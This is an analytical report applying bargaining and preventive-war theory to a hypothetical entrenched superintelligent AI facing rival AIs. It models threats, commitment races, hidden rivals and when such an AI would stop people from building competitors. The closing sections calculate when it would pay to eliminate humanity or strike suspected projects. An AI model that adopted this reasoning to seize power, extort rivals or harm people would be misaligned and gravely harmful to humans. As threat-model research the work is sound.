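Two reasonable AIs could thus know all the same facts and still demand incompatible shares. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. In one of its examples, two players each choose between two actions and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The first action gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. There is a respectable principle for choosing either action, or for tossing a coin to pick one for both players. The first action gives the largest total, the second gives the most to the worse-off player, and the coin toss gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product.

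The researchers trained simple AI agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable outcomes, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together when both agents pursued the same idea of a good joint outcome, and much worse when their ideas differed. In one game, agents mistook an opponent's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

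Letting agents switch between several norms greatly improved coordination, which then failed only if the two agents had no norm in common. But flexible agents could be exploited, because an agent willing to follow either of two norms ended up following whichever one a rigid opponent insisted on. In the main example, a flexible rival would settle for 0.020 from an entrenched AI that accepted only division by strength, and a flexible entrenched AI would give 0.044 to a rival that accepted only equal gains. Each therefore has a reason to be rigid, and the rival loses less by being rigid.

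These were small agents in simple games, and they couldn't discuss their principles. More capable AIs might find a rule that both accept. Kıbrıs describes a game by van Damme in which each party proposes a bargaining rule. If the two results conflict, neither party can get more than its own rule gave it, and they apply both rules again to the deals that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to propose Nash's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) also concludes that Nash's solution could be a good focal point, an outcome that each party picks because it expects the other to.

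*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* gives less reason for optimism. In this experiment, people divided an amount that could turn out larger or smaller than expected, and one party bore that risk. People had more trouble agreeing under this arrangement, apparently because the risk gave them competing ideas of a fair split. An entrenched AI that promised a rival a fixed amount and kept whatever remained would bear this kind of risk.

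If the AIs can't agree on a rule, they may still avoid a fight. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests accepting a deal that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. A rival that considered 0.044 fair could apply this by accepting an offer of 0.020 slightly less than 51% of the time and fighting otherwise. The entrenched AI would then expect a little less than the 0.956 it could have kept by offering 0.044, so low offers would gain it nothing.

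In the discussion of that post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each party get what the other considers its fair share. The rival would receive 0.020 and the entrenched AI 0.956, and they would leave the remaining 0.024 unused. This would waste nearly half the surplus, but both would do better than in a fight. One objection in the discussion was that a party's idea of fairness then affects only its opponent's payoff, so the party could threaten to be less generous without lowering its own.

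In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The aim is to find agreements that reduce the damage from conflict without requiring the parties to agree about fairness. The two AIs might agree, for example, that any fight between them will destroy only 0.01. But with d at 0.01, Nash's solution would give the rival 0.025 instead of 0.044. For the rival to accept the agreement, the AIs would have to negotiate as if a fight would still destroy 0.05, and limit the damage only if the talks failed.

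## Threats to destroy, and whether the entrenched AI would pay

The rival could also make a fight more destructive. Its share in Nash's solution rises with d, so it has a reason to prepare to destroy as much as it can and then offer not to. How much it gains depends on whether the entrenched AI believes the threat and gives in to threats it believes.

### Choosing a threat

In 1953 Nash let the parties choose their own disagreement point. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes this bargaining in two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if the talks fail, and the two declarations determine the disagreement point. Then the parties coordinate to get as much as possible and share the gains fairly. Each party chooses its threat in the first stage knowing how the gains will be shared in the second.

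If the parties can transfer payoffs to each other, as two AIs dividing resources can, the result has a simple form, which Kohlberg and Neyman credit to Lloyd Shapley. Let v be the rival's disagreement payoff minus the entrenched AI's. The total to divide is 1, so the rival gets

(1 + v)/2

With d at 0.05, v is 0.019 − 0.931 = −0.912, and the rival gets 0.044, as before. The next table shows what changes if the rival can make a fight destroy 0.30 or more of all resources while its chance of winning stays at 2%.

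| Fraction a fight destroys | Rival's value from fighting | Entrenched AI's value from fighting | v | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.931 | −0.912 | 0.044 |
| 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.686 | −0.672 | 0.164 |
| 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.392 | −0.384 | 0.308 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The threat to destroy 0.30 nearly quadruples the rival's share. A rival that could destroy everything would get half, however small its chance of winning.

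The rival wants to maximize v and the entrenched AI wants to minimize it, so a threat helps the party making it only if the other party would lose more from its being carried out. If the rival destroyed 0.30 instead of 0.05, it would lose an additional 0.005 and the entrenched AI would lose an additional 0.245. The rival gains half the difference, 0.12, by making the larger threat.

The entrenched AI can make threats too, but the rival has very little to lose. Even if the entrenched AI could threaten, at no loss to itself, to leave the rival with nothing, the rival's share would fall by less than 0.01. The entrenched AI would gain much more by protecting its own resources. Cutting the damage from 0.30 back to 0.05 is worth 0.12 of all resources to it.

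*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a more ordinary example. Two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and split the customers if they choose the same place. One makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most together, $680, if the high-margin vendor had the beach to itself. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat, so v is $200 for the high-margin vendor, which should end up with $440. It earns $600 at the beach and pays the other $160 to stay at the airport.

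Kalai and Kalai point out that all the major bargaining solutions give the same division when side payments like this are possible. They list the conditions this requires, including binding agreements and risk-neutral parties.

Kohlberg and Neyman apply an extension of Nash's theory to people whose power comes from being able to block others, such as a city employee who can hold up building permits. In one example, a large group can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, and the regulator's position is worth 25% of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their combined share rises to 42%. This suggests that an entrenched AI would have to give up a larger share if people built a second rival that could do the same damage.

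The share an obstructor can bargain for falls quickly as obstruction hurts it more. If the regulator's own loss from refusing approval is half the output it blocks, its position is worth only about 6% of that output. In a two-party version where the threat would hurt both equally, the position is worth nothing. The rival's threat is so effective because almost everything the rival would destroy belongs to the entrenched AI.

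### Whether the rival would carry it out

The theory assumes that threats are binding. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) explains that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in what Nash called cooperative games, but can make neither in non-cooperative games.

Suppose the rival can't commit in advance to carrying out its threat, and the talks fail. It can start an ordinary fight, worth 0.019 to it, or a very destructive one, worth 0.014. It will choose the ordinary fight, and an entrenched AI that can predict this will ignore the threat of the destructive one. Harsanyi credits Reinhard Selten with noticing that Nash's definition of equilibrium allows strategies that would be irrational to follow, such as threats that nobody would want to carry out, and with proposing a stricter definition that excludes them.

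Repeating the threat doesn't help the rival if both AIs know which round will be the last. The rival would not carry out the threat in that round, so the entrenched AI would pay nothing then. The rival would therefore gain nothing by following through in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Without a known last round, steady payments become possible. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's one-time setting. A rival that could destroy a little at a time would be closer to the repeated case than one that could only start a war.

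These figures also overstate the rival's reason to hold back. It suffers from the extra destruction only if it wins, and 98% of the time it loses everything anyway. If it fought normally and set off the destruction only after losing, fighting would still be worth 0.019 to it and only 0.686 to the entrenched AI. The formula would then give the rival 0.167. A defeated rival would be indifferent to whether it destroyed the resources, so a little spite or a weak commitment would be enough to make the threat believable. However, it would need a weapon that still worked after its defeat, and the entrenched AI would have strong reason to find and disable that weapon first.

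Credibility isn't an issue if the rival has no less destructive way to fight. If any serious attempt to win would destroy 0.30 of everything, 0.164 is Nash's solution with a larger d. This differs from what most people mean by extortion, where the extortionist threatens to do something that it would not do for its own benefit, and would not bother to threaten if nobody ever gave in.

### Refusing to pay

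One possible reply to Nash's theory is that a wise agent does not pay extortionists. If the rival knows that a threat will get it nothing, it has no reason to make one.

An entrenched AI that gives up the 0.164 keeps 0.836. If it refuses, it keeps 0.956 if the rival backs down and accepts 0.044, but can expect only 0.686 if the rival carries out the threat. Refusing is therefore better if there is less than a 44% chance that the rival will carry out the threat.

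A flat refusal has the drawback that it treats a slightly high demand in the same way as a huge one. Yudkowsky's rule, which is to accept unfair deals just rarely enough that demanding them doesn't pay, is more flexible. Suppose the fair share is 0.044 and the rival demands 0.164. If the entrenched AI accepts with probability q, and the rival carries out its threat otherwise, the rival can expect

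0.164q + 0.014(1 − q)

This equals 0.044 when q is 0.20, so the entrenched AI should accept slightly less than 20% of the time. By the same calculation, it could accept a demand of 0.05 up to 83% of the time, but a demand of 0.30 only about 10% of the time.

The rule is expensive to follow when it fails to deter. Against a rival that makes the demand anyway and carries out its threat when refused, the entrenched AI can expect about

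0.20 × 0.836 + 0.80 × 0.686 = 0.716

That is 0.12 less than it would keep by paying, so once the rival has made a believable threat, the entrenched AI does better to pay. The rule makes sense only because of the threats it prevents. If every rival would threaten an AI that pays, the rule does better than paying as long as it deters more than half of them.

A policy of refusing to pay can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it or thinks it is a bluff. Reputation could help if the entrenched AI expects people to build several rivals, since later ones could see how it treated earlier ones. If it expects to meet only one, the policy can deter that rival only if the rival can predict the refusal from what it knows about the entrenched AI's design.

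A policy meant to discourage extortion can start a war between two AIs that both consider themselves reasonable, because they may disagree about what is fair. An entrenched AI that accepts only division by strength thinks the rival deserves 0.020. It would therefore consider a demand for 0.044 unfair, even though that is the rival's share under Nash's solution without any extra threat. If the alternative is an ordinary fight, then under the rule, it would accept this demand at most 4% of the time and otherwise fight.

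### A solution that ignores some threats

Some researchers have tried to build resistance to threats into the bargaining solution. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, objects to solutions that give the parties a reason to invent ever nastier threats. In a reply, Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this was a real problem and attributed the discomfort to empathy and morality.

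Even if it had no other reason, an entrenched AI would have a selfish reason not to pay in proportion to the damage it fears. If it did, a rival would gain nearly half a unit of resources for every additional unit it could credibly threaten to destroy. The rival, or the people building it, would then have reason to put a lot of effort into weapons, and the entrenched AI would have to choose between larger payments and more spending on defense.

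Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. One party moves first, and the other does whatever is best for itself in response. The first party can give the second just enough to cooperate and keep the remaining gains from that move. If another plan would produce more in total, the second party can propose it and keep the difference. The ROSE value is the average of the results for the two possible orders.

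Suppose the rival's best option for itself without a deal is to start an ordinary fight. If the entrenched AI moves first, it gives the rival 0.019 for peace and keeps 0.981. If the rival moves first, it can choose to fight, which gets it 0.019, and the entrenched AI can then offer the same amount for peace. The ROSE value is therefore 0.019, the same as when the entrenched AI makes a single final offer.

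The rival might also have a weapon that can destroy another 0.25 of all resources. If the weapon would cause the entrenched AI the same loss whether it cooperated or refused, the threat would give it no reason to cooperate, so the ROSE value would not change.

But an extortionist normally promises not to use the weapon if the victim gives in. Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value does not fully protect against such conditional threats, and calls it threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. In the example, a rival that moves first and can make its threat binding can demand 0.314, which leaves the entrenched AI with the 0.686 it would expect from refusing. The rival gets only 0.019 when it moves second, so its average share is 0.167, which is no better for the entrenched AI than the 0.164 the rival gets under Nash.

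The resistance also has a drawback. Kalai and Kalai require that gaining an option never lower a party's value, and they argue that an arbiter should reward parties for revealing what they can do, or at least not punish them. The ROSE value violates this requirement. Diffractor showed that only the ROSE value meets a few reasonable conditions in the simple case where one party can act and the other can only pay, but had no equally satisfying argument for the general case. So a rival could reasonably reject the ROSE value.

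### Racing to commit

A rival's threat, or the entrenched AI's policy of refusing to pay, works best if the other side learns about it before making its own commitment. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, and Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this rush could end in disaster. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

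Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences will threaten anyone they expect to give in. They will also usually give in to threats they believe, unless doing so would badly damage their reputation. Who commits first depends on how much each agent knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not strictly on clock time. An agent that thinks for longer can make wiser commitments, but it may also learn that its opponent has already made one, so agents are under pressure to commit early, with little thought.

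The next table applies this to the two AIs, each of which can stay flexible or commit. The rival can commit to destroying 0.30 unless it gets 0.164, and the entrenched AI can commit to conceding no more than 0.020. Each cell gives the rival's expected share, then the entrenched AI's.

| | Entrenched AI stays flexible | Entrenched AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays flexible | 0.044 and 0.956 | 0.020 and 0.980 |
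| Rival commits | 0.164 and 0.836 | 0.014 and 0.686 |

The rival gains 0.12 by committing if the entrenched AI is flexible and loses 0.006 if the entrenched AI has also committed, so it should commit unless it is more than 95% sure that the entrenched AI has. The entrenched AI can gain only 0.024 by committing and could lose 0.15, so it should commit only if it thinks the rival is less than 14% likely to commit.

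Before a rival exists, the entrenched AI has plenty of time to commit and to make its commitment easy to verify. This head start is valuable if the rival takes the commitment into account. But the rival's builders could design it to insist on a certain share whatever it learns about its opponent. They might do so because they wanted a better bargain or misjudged what the entrenched AI would accept.

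In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and can't avoid all-out war. In this report's main example the two solutions coincide, so a clash between shares of 0.020 and 0.044 is more likely.

One objection is that a capable AI would anticipate this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an AI faces the pressure before it has thought the matter through, so when it commits, it might be less wise than people are. This worry seems more serious for the rival than for an entrenched AI that has had years to prepare.

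Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make lifelong commitments by changing its own code, which people can't do. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to protect its reputation. Besides, people do make such threats, especially where no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

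The Center on Long-Term Risk shares the concern that AIs able to make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands. The same ability could also help them cooperate, for example if each commits to cooperate only with an opponent that has made the same commitment.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, was more optimistic at first. It argued that a superintelligent AI could easily resist its opponent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the opponent. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, leaving only the claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster. A demand of 0.044 against a limit of 0.020 might count as a small overlap, but a demand of 0.164 probably would not.

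### A scenario in which threats work

A fictional scenario from 2026, written with the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, illustrates how much a weaker side might get from the right opponent. Two AIs with goals of their own face a stronger AI that is loyal to the United States. They have amassed conventional and biological weapons, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. In the settlement, which a purpose-built AI will enforce, one gets 50% of space, the other gets 25%, and the stronger AI holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

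Under a values handshake, the two weaker AIs would get 10% between them. Nash's solution for risk-neutral parties would give them no more than half, even if a war would destroy everything. A risk-neutral opponent would concede 75% only if a war would destroy at least 72% of all resources and the weaker AIs had all the bargaining power.

The weaker AIs do better in the scenario because the stronger AI is risk-averse and dreads the death and destruction that a war would cause. The stronger AI also advises the American government against ignoring the threats, because the AIs making them do not fear retaliation as people would. The weaker AIs know this and ask for more than their strength would justify. But they also have a reason to settle, because the stronger AI is improving faster than they are.

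The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that threats would work. Its author thinks the deal could plausibly either hold or collapse, and wrote about it holding largely because that was easier to model.

An entrenched AI might be much harder to extort. If it had removed humanity to keep people from building a rival, it would presumably not give up resources to save lives. Suppose it were also risk-neutral, and its rivals had a combined 10% chance of winning and could destroy 30% of all resources. Nash's solution would give the rivals 22% instead of 75%. They would get that share only if the entrenched AI believed the threat and had no policy of refusing to give in to threats.

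## The view that prevention costs less than any later deal

If an entrenched AI prevents rivals from being built, it never has to give them a share or resist their threats. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the risk of a rival as one reason an AI would get rid of people. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The people might be helpless against the first AI, but the second might not be, so it would be better for the first to "nip that problem in the bud".

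The post compares prevention with two kinds of defense. The AI could build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever people make next, or it could watch people closely enough to shut down every attempt, even as they tried to evade surveillance. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either. The post doesn't discuss letting people build the rival and then bargaining with it.

Soares gives the danger of a rival as one motive among several, since the AI could also use the energy in living things and in the sun. But the AI might act on this motive first. Soares suggests in a footnote that it would take people apart to keep them from creating other AIs, even before it could turn their atoms into something more useful. This motive may also be the strongest. In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano guessed that killing people would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth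 of its resources. If a rival would take a share of 0.019, even a one-in-ten-million chance of meeting one is an expected loss of 1.9 billionths, which is more than the top of Christiano's range.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses how AIs might treat each other. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a single AI will make a breakthrough, use its head start to dominate potential competitors, and control the whole world. They add that if there were several AIs instead, these might build a joint successor that combined their goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. So they think AIs could settle with each other. An AI with a long head start might still refuse to settle with a latecomer, and the theory of preventive war gives a condition under which it would.

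### When fighting now beats a later deal

Powell derives the condition by repeating the single-offer game forever, with the same amount of resources to divide in every round. A fight ends the bargaining permanently, and the winner takes everything from then on, less the fraction d. The weak party's chance of winning is p in the first round and p + Δ in every later round.

If the entrenched AI fights in the first round, it can expect an average of (1 − p)(1 − d) per round, which is 0.931 in the example.

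If the entrenched AI doesn't fight, it can at best keep everything in the first round. From the second round on, the rival can expect (p + Δ)(1 − d) from fighting and won't accept less, so the entrenched AI keeps at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) per round.

One good round counts for almost nothing against all the rounds that follow, provided that the entrenched AI is patient. It therefore fights at once if

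(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

Adding p(1 − d) to both sides and rearranging gives

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is how much the rival's value from fighting will rise, and the right side is what a fight destroys. The rival's present chance of winning no longer appears, so the condition is the same whether that chance is 0.02 or 0.20.

With d at 0.05, the entrenched AI fights if Δ is above 0.053. Suppose p will rise from 0.02 to 0.30, so Δ is 0.28. Once p has risen, the rival will demand at least 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, and the entrenched AI will keep at most 0.715. If it fights now, it can expect 0.931. It keeps 0.715 only if it gets the whole surplus from the later deal. If the two split the surplus equally, it keeps 0.690.

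The obstacle is again that the rival can't commit to what it will do later. Powell finds the same problem in models of coups, long civil wars and politicians who shield their policies from their successors. In each case, the side that is temporarily strong uses its strength because the other side's promises will soon be worthless.

The threshold depends heavily on d:

| Fraction a fight destroys (d) | Entrenched AI's value from fighting now | Smallest Δ that makes fighting now worthwhile | Rival's chance of winning after that rise |
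|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.931 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| 0.20 | 0.784 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 0.30 | 0.686 | 0.429 | 0.449 |
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 1.000 | impossible |

If a fight would destroy very little, the entrenched AI should attack a rival that it expects to grow even slightly, but if a fight would destroy half of all resources, no amount of growth justifies an attack. Even a rival that had become certain to win could get only the remaining half by fighting, so the entrenched AI could avoid a fight by giving it half. The entrenched AI would keep 0.50 of all resources, slightly more than the 0.490 it can expect from fighting now. A rival therefore has reason to acquire destructive weapons not only to bargain for a larger share but also to protect itself while it grows, though they protect it only if it has them before the entrenched AI notices it.

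Patience matters less than one might expect when the rise is large. Suppose that the rival needs one round to grow, and that the entrenched AI's discount factor is δ. It then fights if

δ(p + Δ) > p + d/(1 − d)

For a rise to 0.30, this holds whenever δ is above 0.24, so an AI that cared about the next round only a quarter as much as the current one would still attack. For a rise to 0.08, δ has to be above 0.91.

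### Rivals that are cheap to live with, and rivals that aren't

Powell's condition assumes that the rival wants as much as it can get. A rival that needs only 0.01 of all resources would accept as little as 0.003 even after its chance of winning had reached 0.30, because 0.003 would guarantee it 30% of what it wants. Conceding that share later would take far fewer resources than fighting the rival now. Goldstein mentions a related idea from the study of rising states, that a state content with its position has less reason to demand new terms. But the entrenched AI would have to be sure what the rival wants, and a rival in danger of attack would claim to be content whether or not it was.

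At the other extreme, the entrenched AI might still attack a rival that never grew if guarding against it took enough resources. Powell adds military spending to the model and shows that at least one side prefers war when the two sides' defenses use up more than a fight would destroy. Suppose the entrenched AI could hold the rival to a share of 0.019 but had to spend 0.06 of all resources guarding against it. It would be left with 0.921, less than the 0.931 it could expect from a fight. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it went on indefinitely, might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

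This is close to Soares's reasoning, which compares the resources needed to make everything robust against the next AI with those needed to remove the threat. It needs no assumption about Δ, but it holds only if defenses take a lot of resources. In the example, they would have to take more than 5% of the entrenched AI and the rival's combined resources.

The rival's growth might also depend on what it receives. An AI that gets 4.4% of all resources can use them to build computers and weapons, and then ask for more, so the entrenched AI might refuse even the first concession. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, yet never fight as long as a small concession changes their strength only slightly. The state that is gaining ground asks for a little at a time, and never for so much that the other would rather fight.

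In this model, a jump in strength can start a war, such as the jump from gaining control of a mountain pass. The jump required depends on who makes the offers. If the entrenched AI makes them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), the same 0.053 as before, because the surplus from peace offsets some of its loss. If the rival makes them, it takes the surplus for itself, and a jump of any size can be enough when both AIs are patient. For AIs, the equivalent of a mountain pass might be the amount of computing power the rival needs to design a much better successor.

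### Slow growth

The condition compares the surplus with the rise in the rival's strength from one round to the next, so a rival that grew slowly might seem safe. For example, if p rises from 0.02 to 0.30 over seven rounds, by 0.04 each time, each step adds only 0.038 to the rival's value from fighting, less than the 0.05 that a fight would destroy.

Krainin (2015) shows that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist. A patient AI looks beyond the next round. In the example, the most it can get from peace is everything for seven rounds and a 0.715 share from then on. If it values each round at more than about 82% of the one before, it does better to attack at the start, even though the rival never grows quickly.

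Krainin also finds that a shift in power may lead to war only after some delay. The example suggests that this happens because a fight destroys 5% of the resources in every later round, so postponing it by a round saves that round's 5%. While the rival isn't growing, the entrenched AI loses nothing by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains by postponing an attack by another round if p will rise by less than about 0.008 during that round.

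If a rival's growth started slowly and then sped up, the entrenched AI could thus leave it in peace for a long time and attack shortly before the fast growth began. The rival and its builders would be wrong to take the long peace as a sign that the entrenched AI had accepted them.

### How much a rival might grow

Nobody has a good estimate of Δ for two AIs. The most detailed discussion of AI and shifts in power is Goldstein's, which concerns a war between AIs and people in which the two sides are roughly equal in strength. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the AIs' strength to rise.

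The first is scaling laws. Models' errors fall in a regular way as developers train them on more data with more computing power. This pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, so companies have a reason to keep investing. The second is emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. The last is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs help to make better AIs, and each improvement speeds up the next. Goldstein considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because, unlike slow shifts, they leave the declining side no time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach an accommodation.

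In Goldstein's case, people are the declining side, and they have to decide whether to attack while they still can. An entrenched AI would be in the same position toward a new rival, except that its abilities would improve much more than people's would as computers get better. Since Δ is the change in the rival's chance of winning, it depends on how fast the rival improves relative to its opponent.

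Some of Goldstein's reasons are weaker when applied to two AIs. Scaling laws favor whichever AI has more data and computing power, and the entrenched AI has nearly all of both. It can also improve itself. A rival might still catch up if people had found a better design, or if the entrenched AI had reached a level where further improvement would help little in a fight. Otherwise, p might stay at 0.02 or fall. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who says the motive for preventive war is much weaker if the challenger has limited room to grow, and especially if it is unlikely to overtake the leader.

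Goldstein also points out that there is no obvious way to turn an AI's score on a test into its chance of winning a war. The same difficulty applies to Δ. Rising test scores show that AIs are becoming more capable, but we can't infer from them whether a rival's chance of winning would reach 0.03 or 0.30.

Suppose the entrenched AI thinks the rival will either reach 0.30 or not grow at all, but doesn't know which. If the rival grows, the entrenched AI keeps at most 0.715. If not, it can hold the rival to 0.019 and keep 0.981. Fighting now yields an expected 0.931, which is better than waiting if the rival has more than a 19% chance of growing. So the entrenched AI may attack a rival that would probably have stayed weak.

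Growth also makes surprise attacks more dangerous. Goldstein notes that a rising party that expects an attack may strike first. Powell calculates how large the advantage of striking first must be to make peace impossible. Suppose the rival's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its opponent does. When both are patient, they can't settle if 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, which means a gap of more than 0.053 between the two chances. A rival whose average chance starts at 0.02 can't reach that gap, because its chance can't fall below 0 and so the gap can't exceed 0.04. If its average chance had risen to 0.10, the gap could be large enough, with a chance of 0.13 if it struck first and 0.07 if its opponent did. An entrenched AI that expects this has another reason to act early.

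### Stopping people from building a rival

Powell's condition specifies when the entrenched AI should attack a rival that already exists. Soares's argument is about stopping people from building a rival at all, which requires a separate calculation.

Suppose that prevention costs a fraction c of all resources, and that without it people would build a rival with probability q. Prevention pays if

c < q × loss

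where the loss is the difference between the 1 that the entrenched AI would have with no rival and what it can expect to have with one.

How much the entrenched AI loses depends on what it can do when the rival appears. If it can hold the rival to a deal, it loses the share it concedes, which is between 0.019 and 0.069. If it can't but can attack at once, it can expect to lose 0.069, made up of the 0.05 that the fight destroys and the 0.019 that the rival can expect to win. If it can do neither, it has to bargain after the rival has grown. With p at 0.30, the rival then gets at least 0.285, and as much as 0.335 if it has all the bargaining power.

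The next table shows the most that the entrenched AI should be willing to pay for prevention.

| What the entrenched AI can do about a new rival | Loss | Highest worthwhile c if q = 0.01 | If q = 0.10 | If q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind it to the cheapest deal | 0.019 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 | 0.0095 |
| Attack at once | 0.069 | 0.0007 | 0.0069 | 0.0345 |
| Neither | 0.285 or more | 0.0029 | 0.0285 | 0.1425 |

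This view is correct only if prevention passes the test in the top row. With a 10% chance of a rival, prevention would have to use less than about 0.2% of all resources. If the entrenched AI is worse at making deals or at attacking, prevention can use more and still be worthwhile.

Fast growth raises the loss only in the bottom row. If the entrenched AI can find a new rival and attack it, it loses nothing to the strength that the rival would have gained later. So the claim that rivals would grow quickly doesn't by itself show that an AI would get rid of people. Fast growth gives the entrenched AI a reason to destroy a rival quickly. It adds a reason to stop people from building one only if some rivals would escape notice, or survive the attack, for long enough to grow.

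Finding rivals early would also reduce the loss in the middle row. On its first day, a new AI might have a 0.1% chance of winning and be able to destroy 0.1% of all resources. The entrenched AI would lose about 0.002 by attacking it then. With q at 0.10, prevention would be worthwhile only if it used up less than 0.0002.

However, people might build more than one rival. In Powell's model, the winner of a fight keeps everything forever, but an entrenched AI that destroyed a rival and left its builders alone could face another. If it fought ten rivals in succession, each on the terms of the main example, it could expect to end up with 0.931¹⁰, or about 49% of all resources. It could tolerate an expected loss of about 7% from one fight, but a series of such losses would be ruinous, so stopping the builders would be worth far more than winning any one fight. Each new attempt would probably be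 harder for the builders, though, if the entrenched AI learned from the earlier ones.

Prevention may also be partial. A measure that reduced q from 0.10 to 0.04 would be worth 0.06 times the loss, or 0.0041 if the entrenched AI could attack at once. Partial prevention could be more worthwhile than complete prevention if the last few projects were the hardest to stop.

Timing also affects c. A patient AI gives almost no weight to a one-time cost but full weight to one that recurs every round. This favors permanent solutions over continuous ones, as long as the permanent solution doesn't destroy something the AI would have gone on using. So c depends on whether stopping people requires killing them or only guarding them, but the rule is the same in both cases.

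### When future strength is worth something today

A rival might settle for a share of 0.044 now even if it will be able to get 0.285 later, although that prospect might seem to let it demand a large share from the start.

A rival's future strength can raise its share only if the rival survives long enough to acquire it. An entrenched AI that can attack now will still concede a share of at most 0.069. The prospect of growth may even hurt the rival. If it will stay weak or can bind itself, it can expect a share of 0.044 under Nash's bargaining solution. If it will grow and can't bind itself, the entrenched AI will attack, leaving the rival with an expected share of 0.019.

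A rival that the entrenched AI can't find is in a much better position. Let s be the rival's chance of surviving until it has grown. If we ignore the delay, waiting is worth about 0.285s to it. When s is above about 7%, this is more than the 0.019 it could expect from fighting now. With an even chance of surviving, it would want at least 0.14 today. The entrenched AI might agree, since waiting would give it an even chance of having to concede 0.285 later.

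But the rival has to reveal itself to bargain. If it comes out of hiding to ask for a 0.14 share, it loses the concealment that justified that share, and the entrenched AI can then attack it. To keep its advantage, it would have to negotiate through untraceable messages or keep copies of itself that its opponent couldn't find. Copies would work better, because the rival could expose one to prove that it exists. If it can do neither, it does best to stay silent until it is strong. The entrenched AI then has no chance to make an early deal and may not even know that the rival exists.

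The possibility of hidden rivals is thus the strongest support for the view that prevention is cheaper. It makes the bottom row of the table relevant. It also rules out the alternative to prevention, an early settlement in which the entrenched AI would give up little.

### Attacking on suspicion

The entrenched AI would usually have some hints of what people were doing, such as unexplained electricity use or a group of engineers who had stopped communicating. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this kind of uncertainty in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They note that most large and rapid shifts in power between states come from decisions to arm, whereas the usual models treat growth in power as something that simply happens.

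If everyone would see a state arming, and its opponent would attack to stop it, the state doesn't arm and there is no war. But if the state might arm in secret and finish before its opponent finds out, the opponent may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

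Someone also has to decide to build a new AI. If people knew that the entrenched AI would notice any attempt to build a rival and destroy it, most would see little point in trying. The threat alone would keep q low and use almost no resources. It would work only on people who had something to lose and expected to keep it if they didn't try to build a rival. An AI that was going to kill them anyway couldn't deter them, and one that left them with nothing would struggle to.

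When building is easy to hide, the rule for prevention applies to each suspected project. Suppose that a strike uses 0.01 of all resources and always succeeds, and that the entrenched AI will later lose 0.285 of all resources to a rival that escapes. It should then strike if it thinks there is more than about a 3.5% chance that the project is real. As many as 27 out of every 28 strikes could hit people who were not building a rival. If a strike used only 0.001 of all resources, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%.

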